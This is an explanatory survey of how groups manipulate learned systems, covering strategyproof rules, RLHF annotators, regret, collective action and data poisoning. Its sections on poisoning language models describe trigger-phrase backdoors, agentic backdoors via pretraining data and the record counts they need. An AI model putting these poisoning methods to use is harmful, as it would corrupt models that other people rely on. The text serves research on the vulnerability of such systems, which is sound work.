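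Some recent auctions use neural networks to decide who wins and what they pay. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews how researchers train them. The usual method rewards revenue and penalises the largest gain that one bidder could get by lying while all other bids stay fixed, so the penalty doesn't cover coordinated lies. Even the check on one bidder can fail, because the computer has to search for the most profitable lie and may miss it, which makes the auction look safer than it is.

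### The median

For some decisions, a guarantee against one liar automatically covers groups. Suppose a platform sets a single strictness level for its content filter, from 0 to 10, and five users want 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. If the platform uses the average, 5.4, the user who wants 9 can raise the level to 5.6 by reporting 10. If it uses the median, 5, that user can't raise it, because 10 is above the median just as 9 was.

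A group can't profit either. To raise the median above 5, someone whose ideal is 5 or lower must report a number above 5. The filter was already at least as strict as that person wanted, and now it is stricter. Lowering the median likewise requires someone whose ideal is 5 or higher to report a number below 5, which leaves him worse off. So any group that moves the median, whatever its size, includes a member who loses.

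According to Chen and colleagues, the economist Hervé Moulin proved that on a one-dimensional scale like this, every strategyproof rule is also group-strategyproof. He also showed that every strategyproof rule that treats users alike is a median with fixed extra votes. For five users, the platform adds six votes and takes the median of all eleven. Three extra votes at 0 and three at 10 give the ordinary median. Four at 0 and two at 10 give the second-lowest report, which is 3 in this example. The platform can thus favour a mild filter without giving anyone a reason to lie.

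The result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each user has one ideal level of strictness and likes the filter less the further it is from that level. A user who preferred both a very strict filter and no filter to anything in between would not meet this requirement.

It also requires that users don't pay each other. Suppose each step away from a user's ideal is as bad as losing $1. The users who want 8 and 9 each pay $2 to the user who wants 5, who then reports 8. The median rises to 8, which is worth $3 to each of the two who paid and costs the third user $3. All three are $1 better off. (The median also resists corrupted data, a separate property that a later section covers.)

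### Fitting a line to reports

Most learning systems make different predictions for different people, so a single median isn't enough. The fashion chain Zara, for example, used regression to predict demand for each product at each shop, partly from information the shop managers supplied. Popular items were scarce, and many managers misreported their needs to get more of them.

In Chen and colleagues' model of such a case, each agent has public characteristics that it can't alter, such as a shop's location, and one private number, such as the shop's demand. The platform fits a line (or, with several characteristics, a plane) to the numbers the agents report. Each agent wants the prediction for its own shop to be as close as possible to its true number.

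The usual method, least squares, fits a line by minimising the sum of squared errors. Reports farther from the line pull on it harder, so a manager who wants a higher prediction can get one by exaggerating. Minimising the sum of absolute errors instead, which generalises the median, makes every report pull equally hard, however far it is from the line. Exaggerating then gives the manager no extra pull, and a report on the other side of the line pulls it away from the value the manager wants.

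Ofer Dekel, Felix Fischer and Ariel Procaccia proved that this method is group-strategyproof if the platform uses a suitable tie-breaking rule. Their proof extends the argument about a single manager. If a joint lie leaves no member of a group worse off, each member's prediction must have stayed the same or moved in the direction that member wanted. But the members' honest reports already had as much influence in those directions as the method allows, so the lie can't have added any.

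Chen and colleagues show that the result still holds if the platform gives some agents more weight than others, or adds a standard penalty that discourages overfitting. They also prove it for another family of methods. In the simplest of these, the platform divides the shops into two groups by a public characteristic, such as size, and picks the line for which the median error in each group is zero.

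Not every method built from medians is strategyproof, though. Chen and colleagues found a mistake in an earlier proof that a certain family of median-based rules was strategyproof. In one of their counterexamples, an agent whose true number is 3 gets a prediction of 1 by reporting honestly, but a closer prediction of 1.8 by reporting 1.8.

They also describe strategyproof rules that fail against groups. Under these rules, an agent's report doesn't affect its own prediction, as with the separate price for each buyer. Two agents can then both gain if each lies to improve the other's prediction.

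In the worst case, any strategyproof rule has at least twice the smallest possible squared error. A platform that insists on accuracy close to that of least squares therefore has to accept some manipulation.

The conditions also exclude many real collectives. The proof for absolute errors requires a convex set of possible models, meaning that a blend of any two allowed models is also allowed. Linear regression satisfies this, but neural networks generally don't. Both results also assume that agents can change only their private number. The collective that planted a phrase in its résumés changed the text, and wanted to affect how the model would later treat other people's résumés, so neither of these group-strategyproof results applies to it.

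### Annotators who train language models

Developers adjust language models to people's preferences with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of response the annotators prefer. An annotator who cares about the outcome may misreport their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators, one who cares only about detail and one who cares only about warmth. A developer chooses between two styles of response by adding up the annotators' values for each. The first style has half a unit of each quality, and the second has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, the developer chooses the first style, which scores 1 against 0.75. If the annotator who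 likes detail pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as the other likes it, the first style's score falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses the second. The liar's satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction. This follows from a classic voting theorem that unless the range of possible preferences is restricted, a strategyproof rule must always follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options.

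They therefore restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate from each annotator's comparisons how much that person values each of d qualities.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each quality, take the median across annotators, which gives a range of possible medians because of the margins.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

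The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each quality independently of the others. This is a strong assumption for a language model, because a more detailed response is usually also longer.

If each annotator makes n comparisons, then with high probability the most that one annotator can gain by lying is proportional to κ × √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor κ is large when the annotator's examples leave some possible behaviours poorly tested. To halve the possible gain, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each annotator.

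The loss of total satisfaction has two parts. The first, proportional to √(d/k), arises because the median differs from the average, and it shrinks as the developer adds annotators. The second, proportional to k × √(d/n), comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of annotators. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

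The limit on the gain from lying covers one annotator who lies while the others' data stay fixed. The limit on lost satisfaction assumes that every annotator either reports honestly or uses a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove nothing about groups that lie together, and a small example shows that their method can't be group-strategyproof. Suppose three annotators place these values on two qualities, and the estimates are exact:

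| Annotator | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Satisfaction if all are honest | Satisfaction after A and B trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| B | −1 | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |

With honest reports, the median is −1 for both qualities, so the developer sets both to their minimum, −1. If A and B each report +3 for both qualities, both medians become +3 and the developer sets both to +1. A helps raise a quality he mildly dislikes, and in return B helps raise one that A cares about three times as much. People can trade votes in this way when there are two decisions, even though the median is group-strategyproof for a single decision.

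Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. If each annotator always gives the same answer to the same comparison, and the model meets the same mix of queries in use as in training, then everyone's expected satisfaction is the same as if the model picked an annotator at random for each query and followed that person's choice. This is strategyproof because annotators can't give their votes more weight by exaggerating. The RLHF methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues found not to be strategyproof estimate how strongly each annotator feels, so annotators can gain by exaggerating.

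Wojtowicz and colleagues also define strategyproofness for one agent only, and the same trade defeats their rule. If the three annotators are equally likely to decide each query, quality 1 is decided as A wants one time in three when everyone is honest and two times in three after the trade. Quality 2 is decided as A wants less often, by the same amount, but A cares about it only a third as much as quality 1.

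In the worst case, following a random annotator gives a tiny fraction of the best possible total satisfaction. This happens when a few people feel strongly and the majority mildly disagrees with them. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rule on four sets of real choices, including comparisons of language model responses by 2,387 annotators, and found only limited losses.

### Members who want to do damage

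Group-strategyproofness limits what liars can gain, judged by their own preferences about the result, but not the harm they can do to others. In the filter example, the users who want 5, 8 and 9 could all report 0, which would bring the median down to 0 and in effect switch the filter off. All three would lose according to those preferences, so the theorem would still hold, but they would have succeeded if their real aim was to wreck the filter.

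Chen and colleagues choose this limitation deliberately. They think it is often too pessimistic to assume that someone wants to sabotage the algorithm, so they study people who lie for their own benefit. This seems reasonable for shop managers who want more stock, but it is less reasonable for a rival firm that wants a competitor's products to rank badly. The theorem assumes that agents care only about their own predictions, whereas the rival firm cares about predictions for others.

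The theorem also assumes a fixed set of people who each submit one report. A user who wants a filter level of 9 could open four extra accounts and report 9 from all five. The median of the nine reports would then be 9. One person using fake accounts (a Sybil attack) can therefore profit under a rule that no group of real users could exploit.

### A guarantee that already covers groups

Eleven buyers together can manipulate the learned price even though no single buyer can, but some single-agent guarantees do cover groups, such as the median's. So does any guarantee that holds even if a single opponent controls everything except the platform's own choices, since a coalition can't control more than that.

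Guarantees about regret are of this kind. Suppose a platform chooses between a price of $10 and a price of $6 every day for a year. Its *external regret* is the extra revenue it would have earned by charging the best single price all year, given how customers actually behaved. Its *swap regret* also considers replacing one price with another throughout, such as charging $6 on every day it had charged $10. An algorithm has no regret of either type if its average daily regret of that type shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the customers do. Brânzei and colleagues design such algorithms for bidders and treat all the other bidders as one "giant adversarial player", so their analysis already covers a colluding ring of any size.

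Swap regret matters because an opponent can exploit many algorithms that have low external regret. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes how, in some games, an opponent can earn far more by switching strategies halfway through than by following any fixed strategy. In one auction model, a seller can take the entire value of the items from a bidder who uses one of these exploitable algorithms. Against an algorithm with no swap regret, an opponent can't do significantly better than by following one fixed strategy throughout.

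The opponent can be a coalition acting as one player. So if the other customers behave steadily, an algorithm with no swap regret protects a platform against groups of any size that try to profit by changing their behaviour over time.

Low regret doesn't protect the platform against a group that behaves the same way every day. Suppose eleven of the high-value buyers always refuse to pay $10. The platform can then sell 59 copies at $10 or 100 copies at $6, so it learns to charge $6. Its regret is practically zero, because $6 is the best price for customers who behave like this, but it earns $100 a day less than it would from honest customers. #DeclineNow's $7 minimum was a fixed strategy of this sort. Regret compares the platform's choices with other choices it could have made against the same behaviour, not with what would have happened without the coalition.

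The guarantee also weakens when there are several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers an online marketplace where each seller uses a learning algorithm and the owner tries to exploit them. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may profit by changing strategy over time. The sellers could prevent this by sharing secret random numbers and acting as a single learner, but competitors may not trust each other enough, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

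Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without shared randomness. These algorithms must compute an equilibrium of a game among the sellers in every round, which is impractical for large games. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithms can give the same protection in every game.

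## How large a group must be to change what a model learns

When a platform has no guarantee against manipulation by groups, its safety depends on how many people it takes to manipulate its model. Hardt and colleagues, who began the formal study of that number, found that a group with well under 1% of the training data can sometimes control how a model responds to a pattern the group has chosen. Their theory suggests that other goals may require a far larger share of the data.

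### The theorem on planted signals

To plant a signal, as in the earlier résumé example, members make an agreed change, g, to the features of their records (a résumé's text) and attach a target label, y* (a skill). Success is the probability that the trained classifier f gives the target label to a randomly chosen person who later makes the same change:

S(α) = Pr[f(g(x)) = y*].

Suppose the classifier is ideal, meaning that for every pattern of features it picks the label that most often goes with that pattern in the training data. The collective then competes only with ordinary records that already contain the signal. Let ξ be the share of ordinary records that contain it, and let Δ be the largest lead that another label has over the target label among those records. Hardt and colleagues prove that

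S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

If a platform has a million records and a phrase occurs in 0.1% of the ordinary ones, the worst case for the collective is that all the ordinary records with the phrase carry the same rival label, so Δ = 1. A collective with 1,000 records, or 0.1% of the data, would then outnumber the 999 ordinary records with the phrase by one. If 40% of those ordinary records already had the target label and 60% had one other label, Δ would be 0.2, and slightly more than 200 records would be enough.

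The theorem guarantees less than this head count suggests. With Δ = 1, it guarantees a success rate of only 0.1% for a collective of 1,000, 50% for 2,000 and 90% for 10,000. The guarantee is lower because it must also hold for signals that come in several versions, such as a phrase with different wordings. Suppose 2,000 members split into groups of 200, one for each of ten versions, while the 1,000 or so ordinary records all fall on five of them. The collective then wins on the five versions with no ordinary records but at best ties on the other five.

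If the signal never occurs in ordinary data, ξ is zero, and a single record would teach it to an ideal classifier. Real classifiers miss some patterns. Hardt and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the classifier is ideal for some data set that differs from the real one by a fraction ε. In 2024 they corrected how ε enters their theorem. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the collective has to exceed the opposition by more than ε/(1 − ε) of all the data. If ε is 1%, a collective with less than about 1% of the data has no guarantee, however rare its signal. Better training reduces ε and therefore makes a model easier for small groups to influence.

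### Goals that take more people

Members can't always change their labels. A freelancer can edit a résumé but may have no say in how the platform tags it. In that case only the members who already have the target label can usefully plant the signal. Let p be the smallest chance, for any pattern of features, that an ordinary record has the target label. For an ideal classifier, the guarantee becomes

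S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ.

If p = 10% and a phrase occurs in 0.1% of records, a group needs 9% of the data to guarantee a 90% success rate. If members could also change their labels, 1% would be enough.

A collective may instead want the model to ignore something, such as gaps in employment. Members then submit their records with whichever label would be most likely if nobody could see the gap. The guarantee depends on τ, which measures how much the unwanted feature shifts the probabilities of the labels, on average:

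S(α) ≥ 1 − 2 × ((1 − α)/α) × τ.

If gaps shift the probabilities by five percentage points on average, the collective needs half of all the data to guarantee a 90% success rate. Battiloro and colleagues explain the difference. A collective can choose a rare feature to plant, but when it tries to remove an existing pattern, everyone else's data keep supporting that pattern.

Other collectives want to move the model as a whole towards particular settings. At those settings, the ordinary data pull the model away with an average force a, and the members' records pull in the opposite direction with an average force b. Hardt and colleagues show that, for models whose error has a single lowest point, the collective can succeed if it controls a share a/(a + b) of the data. In the game with an average rating of 0.72, for example, if the target is 0.70, the ordinary ratings pull upwards by 0.02 and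 a rating of zero pulls downwards by 0.70. The collective therefore needs 0.02/0.72, or 2.8% of the raters. That is 28 people in 1,000, compared with 20 in the earlier example, because those 20 would all have given the top rating, whereas the theory assumes that members are a random sample whose honest ratings would have averaged 0.72.

The formula also shows why limits on individual influence matter. If nothing limits b, a tiny group with extreme records can move the model anywhere.

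### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each person had, and kept the rest for testing. The collective was a random sample of the training résumés. Its signal was a small dash every 20 words, as in the résumé test in *Crowding Out The Noise*. No other résumé contained that symbol. They again measured success on test résumés with the dash added, over more than 2,000 training runs.

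When members changed both the text and the label of their résumés, the collective reliably controlled the model's prediction with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When members could change only the text, the collective needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, which was about 1% of the data for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. Even then, the model included the target skill among its predictions, but the collective couldn't reliably make it the top prediction.

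Two further tests support the theory. When the researchers gave some résumés random labels, which weakened the competing patterns, the text-only collective succeeded much more often. When they stopped training early, it succeeded less often. The spacing of the dashes made little difference, as one would expect if only the symbol's rarity matters.

The experiment used a symbol that ordinary résumés never contain, which is the easiest case for a collective. A platform that removed unusual symbols before training would probably have defeated this signal, though members could switch to a rare but ordinary-looking phrase. Members also followed the plan perfectly, because a computer edited their résumés.

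### Fans and playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied a group with less control over the data. They simulated fans who add one new song to their existing playlists so that a streaming service will recommend it to other people. They used a million playlists that Spotify users had created between 2010 and 2017, and a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer had used for its customers. They treated each playlist as one person and chose the group's members at random.

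They measured success by *amplification*, the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song, divided by the share of training playlists that contained it. An amplification of 1 means that the model recommends the song in proportion to its presence in the training data.

The model recommends only the songs that rank highest for a given playlist, so a little support in many different places earns nothing. The fans did much better when they coordinated where in each playlist to put the song and concentrated on places where few other songs competed:

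| Collective's share of playlists | Amplification with coordinated placement | Amplification with random placement | Playlists that get the song, with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% |

Amplification peaked at 25, and the song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song equally common in the training data. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the group that achieved this, giving less than 0.01% of the data in its summary but 0.025% in its detailed results.

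These multiples are large because the starting point is tiny. With 0.02% of the playlists, the fans got their song recommended for about one playlist in 200. That could matter a great deal to an unknown artist, but listeners would hardly notice it. A platform that checks only overall accuracy would probably miss the campaign too, because the quality of its recommendations barely changed. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, less than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced a song that the listener would have wanted.

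The coordinated fans in the table knew how common every song was in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also tried estimates based on public streaming counts from 2024, years after people had made the playlists. With these, a collective of 1% kept over 85% of its amplification and one of 0.1% kept about half. (Groups can also pool their own data to make such estimates, which the next section takes up.)

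### Share of the data or number of records

Influencing a larger platform does not always take a larger group, although the mixture model suggests it does by describing a collective by its share, α. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others, reports one such case. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, and here the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 altered documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The researchers then tested whether the trained models also produced gibberish after the phrase.

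The manipulation worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold while the effect stayed about the same. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples. In fine-tuning, increasing the honest examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of altered ones needed.

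These results fit the theorem better than they first appear to. Ordinary text never contained the trigger, so ξ was practically zero and nothing counteracted the altered documents. The remaining obstacle was getting the model to learn the pattern, which Souly and colleagues suggest takes a certain number of training steps on altered examples. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

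If ordinary records already contain the collective's signal, the collective needs more records on a larger platform. For example, if a phrase occurs in 0.1% of ordinary records and always appears with a different label from the one the collective wants, the collective needs about 10 records on a platform with 10,000 and about 100,000 on a platform with 100 million. Its effect on an average rating also depends on its share of the ratings, because every honest rating offsets its own. Growth therefore protects a platform against groups that want to change something already common in the data, but gives little protection against groups that introduce something new.

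Two 2026 papers suggest limits on how far the figure of 250 extends. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests triggers for harmful actions by AI agents, which are probably harder to learn than gibberish. In one experiment, altered data made up 0.1% of the training text for a 4-billion-parameter model, hundreds of times the share in Souly's largest model. After fine-tuning, the trigger worked in only 22.5% of cases, even with 32 attempts at each. The rate was still 20% after further training, which bears on whether such effects survive the later stages of a model's development, a question Souly and colleagues left open. The experiment used a single training run, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

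In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers added comments to public discussions to make models favour one of two rivals. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, chose the promoted rival 55% of the time when trained without altered text. This rose to 58% when altered text made up 0.001% of the training data, 65% at 0.01% and 74% at 0.1%. There was no sudden threshold, perhaps because ordinary text also discusses the two rivals and continues to influence the model. With the same share of altered text, models of different sizes shifted by similar amounts, but larger ones kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. The smallest kept about 40%, and models with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%. The experiment varied the share of altered text, so it doesn't test whether a fixed number of documents would have worked.

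### How many people the records represent

Critical mass is measured as a share of the data, so the number of people needed to reach it depends on how many records each person can supply. On the freelancing platform, 125 résumés would normally require 125 freelancers, but one person could write 250 web pages. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that a single attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set.

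Playlists fall in between. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner assume one per person, but they acknowledge that someone who controls many playlists could use the same methods for private ends. A platform should therefore find out how many records one person can contribute, and how easily, before it estimates the critical mass a group would need to threaten it.

### Free riding

If fewer than 125 people can control how a model reads résumés, collectives might be expected to succeed everywhere. One reason they don't is that each person has little incentive to join. Hardt and colleagues adapt Olson's argument about this. Suppose joining costs each person c. A member gains S(α), and an outsider gains γS(α), where γ is the part of the benefit that people can enjoy without joining. Joining is worthwhile only if

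S(α) − c > γS(α), or equivalently S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, everyone has a reason to join once the collective succeeds 40% of the time, and the collective then sustains itself. An organiser could pay the first members until the collective reached that point, which would have taken fewer than 125 people in the résumé experiment.

If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, however, the required success rate is 200%, which is impossible. Planted signals are especially exposed to this problem. Anyone who hears that a phrase works can add it to a résumé later, without having helped to train the model. A collective could keep the phrase secret, but that would make recruiting members harder.

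Sigg and colleagues' model of #DeclineNow shows that γ can depend on market conditions. When drivers are plentiful, a driver may earn no more by joining the campaign than by staying out, because outsiders take the refused orders at the higher prices. γ is then close to 1 or even above it, and recruiting more members doesn't solve the problem. The campaign can raise average pay even while each member would earn more by leaving.

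### Members who make mistakes

*Sync or Sink* repeats the résumé experiment with members who sometimes get the instructions wrong. Some insert the wrong character, some put the right one in the wrong places, and in some versions these members also submit a random label. A collective with 0.5% of the data succeeded nearly every time when everyone followed the plan. Its success rate fell below 60% when half the members got both the character and the label wrong, but fell only slightly when they got just the character wrong.

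A smaller group can do better than a larger but less careful one. Among 20,000 training résumés, a collective of 0.25% (about 50 members) in which 10% made mistakes outperformed one of 0.5% (about 100 members) in which 40% did. The larger group still had more members who followed the plan, about 60 compared with 45, so the mistaken résumés must have done active harm, probably because the model learned from them that similar characters go with random labels.

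The paper's theorem has a term for this harm. For an ideal classifier, the guarantee for members who follow the plan falls by

(α₂/α₁) × (overlap) × (lead of competing labels),

where α₁ is the share of the data from members who follow the plan and α₂ is the share from those who don't. The overlap is the proportion of the mistaken records that contain the intended signal anyway. A member who forgets the phrase altogether adds nothing to this term, but one who includes the phrase with the wrong label adds a lot.

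The same reasoning applies to infiltrators, who could join a campaign and deliberately spread wrong labels. But mistakes and free riding don't protect a platform much against a Sybil operator, because one person who controls a hundred accounts can write the same text from all of them and keeps the whole benefit. These obstacles mostly hinder volunteers, such as workers and fans, who may have a better claim to influence the system.

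### Rival collectives

A platform's users may form several collectives with different aims. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, ran the résumé experiment with two groups at once. In the worst case, groups that each succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone fell to about 25% when both acted at once.

Two groups using different labels interfered with each other even though they had also planted different characters. The researchers traced this to the language model's first step, which converts text into units from a fixed vocabulary. Neither character was in the vocabulary, so the model treated both as the same unknown symbol. One group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. When both characters were in the vocabulary, the groups sometimes helped each other. Organisers who can't inspect the model have no easy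 way to predict whether another group will help or hinder theirs.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who rated films. Two groups that promoted different films helped each other, but a group that promoted films and one that demoted others hindered each other. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

Battiloro and colleagues provide a theory for any number of collectives. To one collective, another is an ally if its records link the same signal to the same label, neutral if they don't contain the signal, and an adversary if they link the signal to another label. Suppose four collectives each have 0.05% of the data, and each phrase they might plant occurs with a rival label in 0.1% of ordinary records. If all four plant the same phrase with the same label, their combined 0.2% outweighs the ordinary records and they succeed. If each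 plants a different phrase, each has only its own 0.05% and fails. If they plant the same phrase with four different labels, their records cancel out and none succeeds.

The paper calculated guaranteed success rates for four collectives that together had 40% of a simulated data set of 500,000 records. For groups of similar size, the average guarantee was 97% when all four chose the same label and close to zero when they chose different labels. These are lower bounds, so the groups might succeed much more often in practice. In a simulation with two collectives and 2 million records, one group needed at least 31,000 records for a guaranteed success rate of 10%.

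The researchers also trained real classifiers on simulated data and US census records. In 118 of 120 tests, the collectives did at least as well as the theory guaranteed. Both exceptions involved a simple model that couldn't represent the pattern in the data, which broke one of the theorem's assumptions.

A collective needs to know how much other groups' records conflict with its signal to calculate its guarantee exactly. Battiloro and colleagues suggest that the platform or a trusted third party could publish this as a single total, without revealing any group's plan. A platform that wanted to limit collective influence would have little reason to publish it, since groups that don't know how much they conflict may cancel out each other's influence.

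## What a cartel gains by pooling its data

The number of people needed to plant a signal depends on how often the signal already occurs in everyone else's records, and with which labels. An organiser can't see those records. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gauthier and colleagues examine how much a group can work out from its own members' records.

A group controls more records than a single manipulator, and it also knows more, because its members can compare their honest records before altering them. The effect of the altered records depends mainly on the group's share of the data, α. The accuracy of the group's knowledge depends on its number of members, so a thousand people chosen at random learn about as much about a platform with ten million users as about one with 20,000.

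Gauthier and colleagues warn that a cartel may defeat an algorithm that is robust to any single agent. This warning motivates their work, but they do not prove it. None of their theorems covers an algorithm with a defence; their platform trains an ordinary classifier on whatever data it receives. In their main example, a single user could not change any of the predictions in question, because even the smallest lead the user would have to overturn is nearly 3,000 records in a million.

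### Estimating the population from the members

Suppose the members want to know what share of all the cars on a review site are diesel SUVs with a rating of "Poor". They count how many of their own records fit. If the members are a random sample of users, their share will be close to the true one, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, an estimate from k members is too low by at most

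R = √(ln(1/δ) / 2k).

The same limit applies to estimates that are too high. With δ = 0.05, it gives:

| Members who pool their records | Largest error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.027 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 |

A share always lies between 0 and 1, so one person learns nothing from an estimate with an error limit of 1.22. A hundred people can estimate the share to within 12 percentage points, and 50,000 can estimate it to within about half a point. To halve the error, a cartel needs four times as many members.

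A Sybil operator gets only one of the two advantages, because 2,000 fake accounts supply 2,000 altered records but no information about real users. People can also pool their data without altering it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, mention OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected data donated by the public to reverse-engineer a secret German credit score.

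### Planting, unplanting and erasing

Gauthier and colleagues simulate a site that collects one car from each user, with 18 features and a rating of Excellent, Good, Average or Poor. The site learns to predict the rating from the features. A collective campaigns against a particular diesel SUV, which 17 of the features define. The remaining feature, the country of manufacture, has five possible values (C1 to C5), so the SUV comes in five versions. The collective may have one of three goals:

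| Goal | What each member submits | Must members estimate anything to choose the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| *Planting*: the model rates the SUV Poor | The SUV, with the rating Poor | No |
| *Unplanting*: the model stops rating the SUV Excellent | The SUV, with the most common rating other than Excellent for that version | Yes |
| *Erasing*: the model rates a car the same whether or not it has the SUV's features | The member's own car, with the most common rating for the SUV from the same country | Yes |

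For all three goals, members need estimates to predict how well the plan will work.

Unplanting is easier than planting because members can use any rating except Excellent. They do better planting whichever rating is already second most common than planting Good for every version, since the second rating needs the smallest increase to overtake Excellent. In four of the countries, the second rating is Good, which is about half as common as Excellent. In C4, nobody rates the SUV Good, and Poor is second. Members can learn which rating is second only from their own records.

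Erasing needs far more data. Each member keeps the features of their own car, so the altered records are spread over about 2.4 billion combinations of features instead of five. The theorem also requires enough members to identify the most common rating for each version of the SUV with near certainty. In the car data, the smallest lead of one rating over the next is 0.29% of all records. By the paper's formula, identifying a lead that small would take more than six million members, but the platform has only one million users. Gauthier and colleagues accept that this guarantee will usually be impractical.

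### The planting guarantee, term by term

Let n be the number of members and N the number of users. The members can count on winning a version of the SUV if

(n/N) × (p − 2R(n)) − ((N − n)/N) × (d + 2R(n) + 2R(N − n)) − ε/(1 − ε) > 0.

The first term represents the collective's influence. In it, p is the proportion of the collective's altered records that show this version, and multiplying p by n/N gives those records' share of all the data.

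The second is d, the resistance from everyone else. It is the number of ordinary records in which this version has its most common rating other than Poor, minus the number in which it is rated Poor, divided by the total number of ordinary records. Members estimate d from their own records before altering them.

The last term makes the same allowance for an imperfect classifier as the earlier theorem on planted signals. The members can't observe ε, so they have to assume a value. Gauthier and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments.

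The R terms are the Hoeffding errors, and all of them count against the collective. In this example, 52 separate estimates must all be right at once, so each gets only 1/52 of the permitted 5% chance of failure. This raises the error for 2,000 members from 0.027 to 0.042.

The collective then adds up the shares of its altered records that belong to winning versions. Its guaranteed success rate is this total minus two more small error terms. Success rises in steps because the collective either outweighs the opposition on a version or doesn't. The earlier population-level theory gave a smooth curve that hid these steps.

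The paper's counts can be used to estimate where the collective's success jumps, if we assume that each country's share of all cars equals its share of these SUVs and leave out the error terms. Version C4 makes up 14% of the altered records, and Excellent leads Poor there by 0.29% of all ordinary records. The collective wins C4 when α × 14% exceeds (1 − α) × 0.29%, which happens at α = 2.0%. It wins the other four at about 3.9%. Its success is therefore zero below 2%, 14% between 2% and about 3.9%, and 100% above that. C3 has three times as many cars as any other country but is no harder to win, because three times as many members submit that version.

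With the error terms included, the members can be sure of C3 once they make up 7.7% of users, C4 at 12% and the rest at about 13%. The order has changed because the errors are equally large for every version and so matter least for the most common one. As a result, the collective is slow to recognise C4 as the easiest target.

### What happened in the simulation

The main experiment had one million users and tested the trained model on 100,000 further records. According to the guarantee, the collective needed about 10% of users for planting to have a significant effect. In the tests, just under 5% was enough, close to the 3.9% estimated from the counts. Battiloro and colleagues later recalculated the guarantees with their own program, and their results matched the originals to within 0.002 at almost every collective size. The guarantee for Poor rose only as the collective grew from 6% to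 16% of users.

The rating Excellent shows how cautious the guarantee is. The model already gave every version of the SUV that rating, so a collective trying to plant it would have succeeded without doing anything. Yet a small collective couldn't guarantee any success, because its estimates were too rough to confirm that Excellent was ahead of the other ratings.

Much of this caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, whose error bound is as wide for rare properties as for common ones. If 0.3% of records have some property, an estimate from 2,000 members is typically wrong by about 0.12 percentage points, but the bound is 2.7 points. Gauthier and colleagues expect sharper inequalities to narrow the gap between the guarantee and the observed result.

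For unplanting, the guarantee again required about 10% of users, while about 3% was enough in practice. The collective first used some of its members' records, ideally about 2,000, to find the second most common rating for each version. Of 100 members, only about seven would own one of these SUVs, or roughly one for each of the smaller countries. Of 2,000, about 140 would, which gives some 20 for each smaller country and usually reveals the right rating. Using more records weakens the guarantee, because the members can't reuse them to measure the opposition. Reusing them would overstate the strength of a rating that came second partly by luck.

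Two thousand estimators were also enough in Battiloro and colleagues' simulation of two collectives, which used different data. Guarantees based on 2,000 and 10,000 estimators differed by no more than 0.02, but with 100 estimators, four of the ten guarantees they compared changed by more than 0.1.

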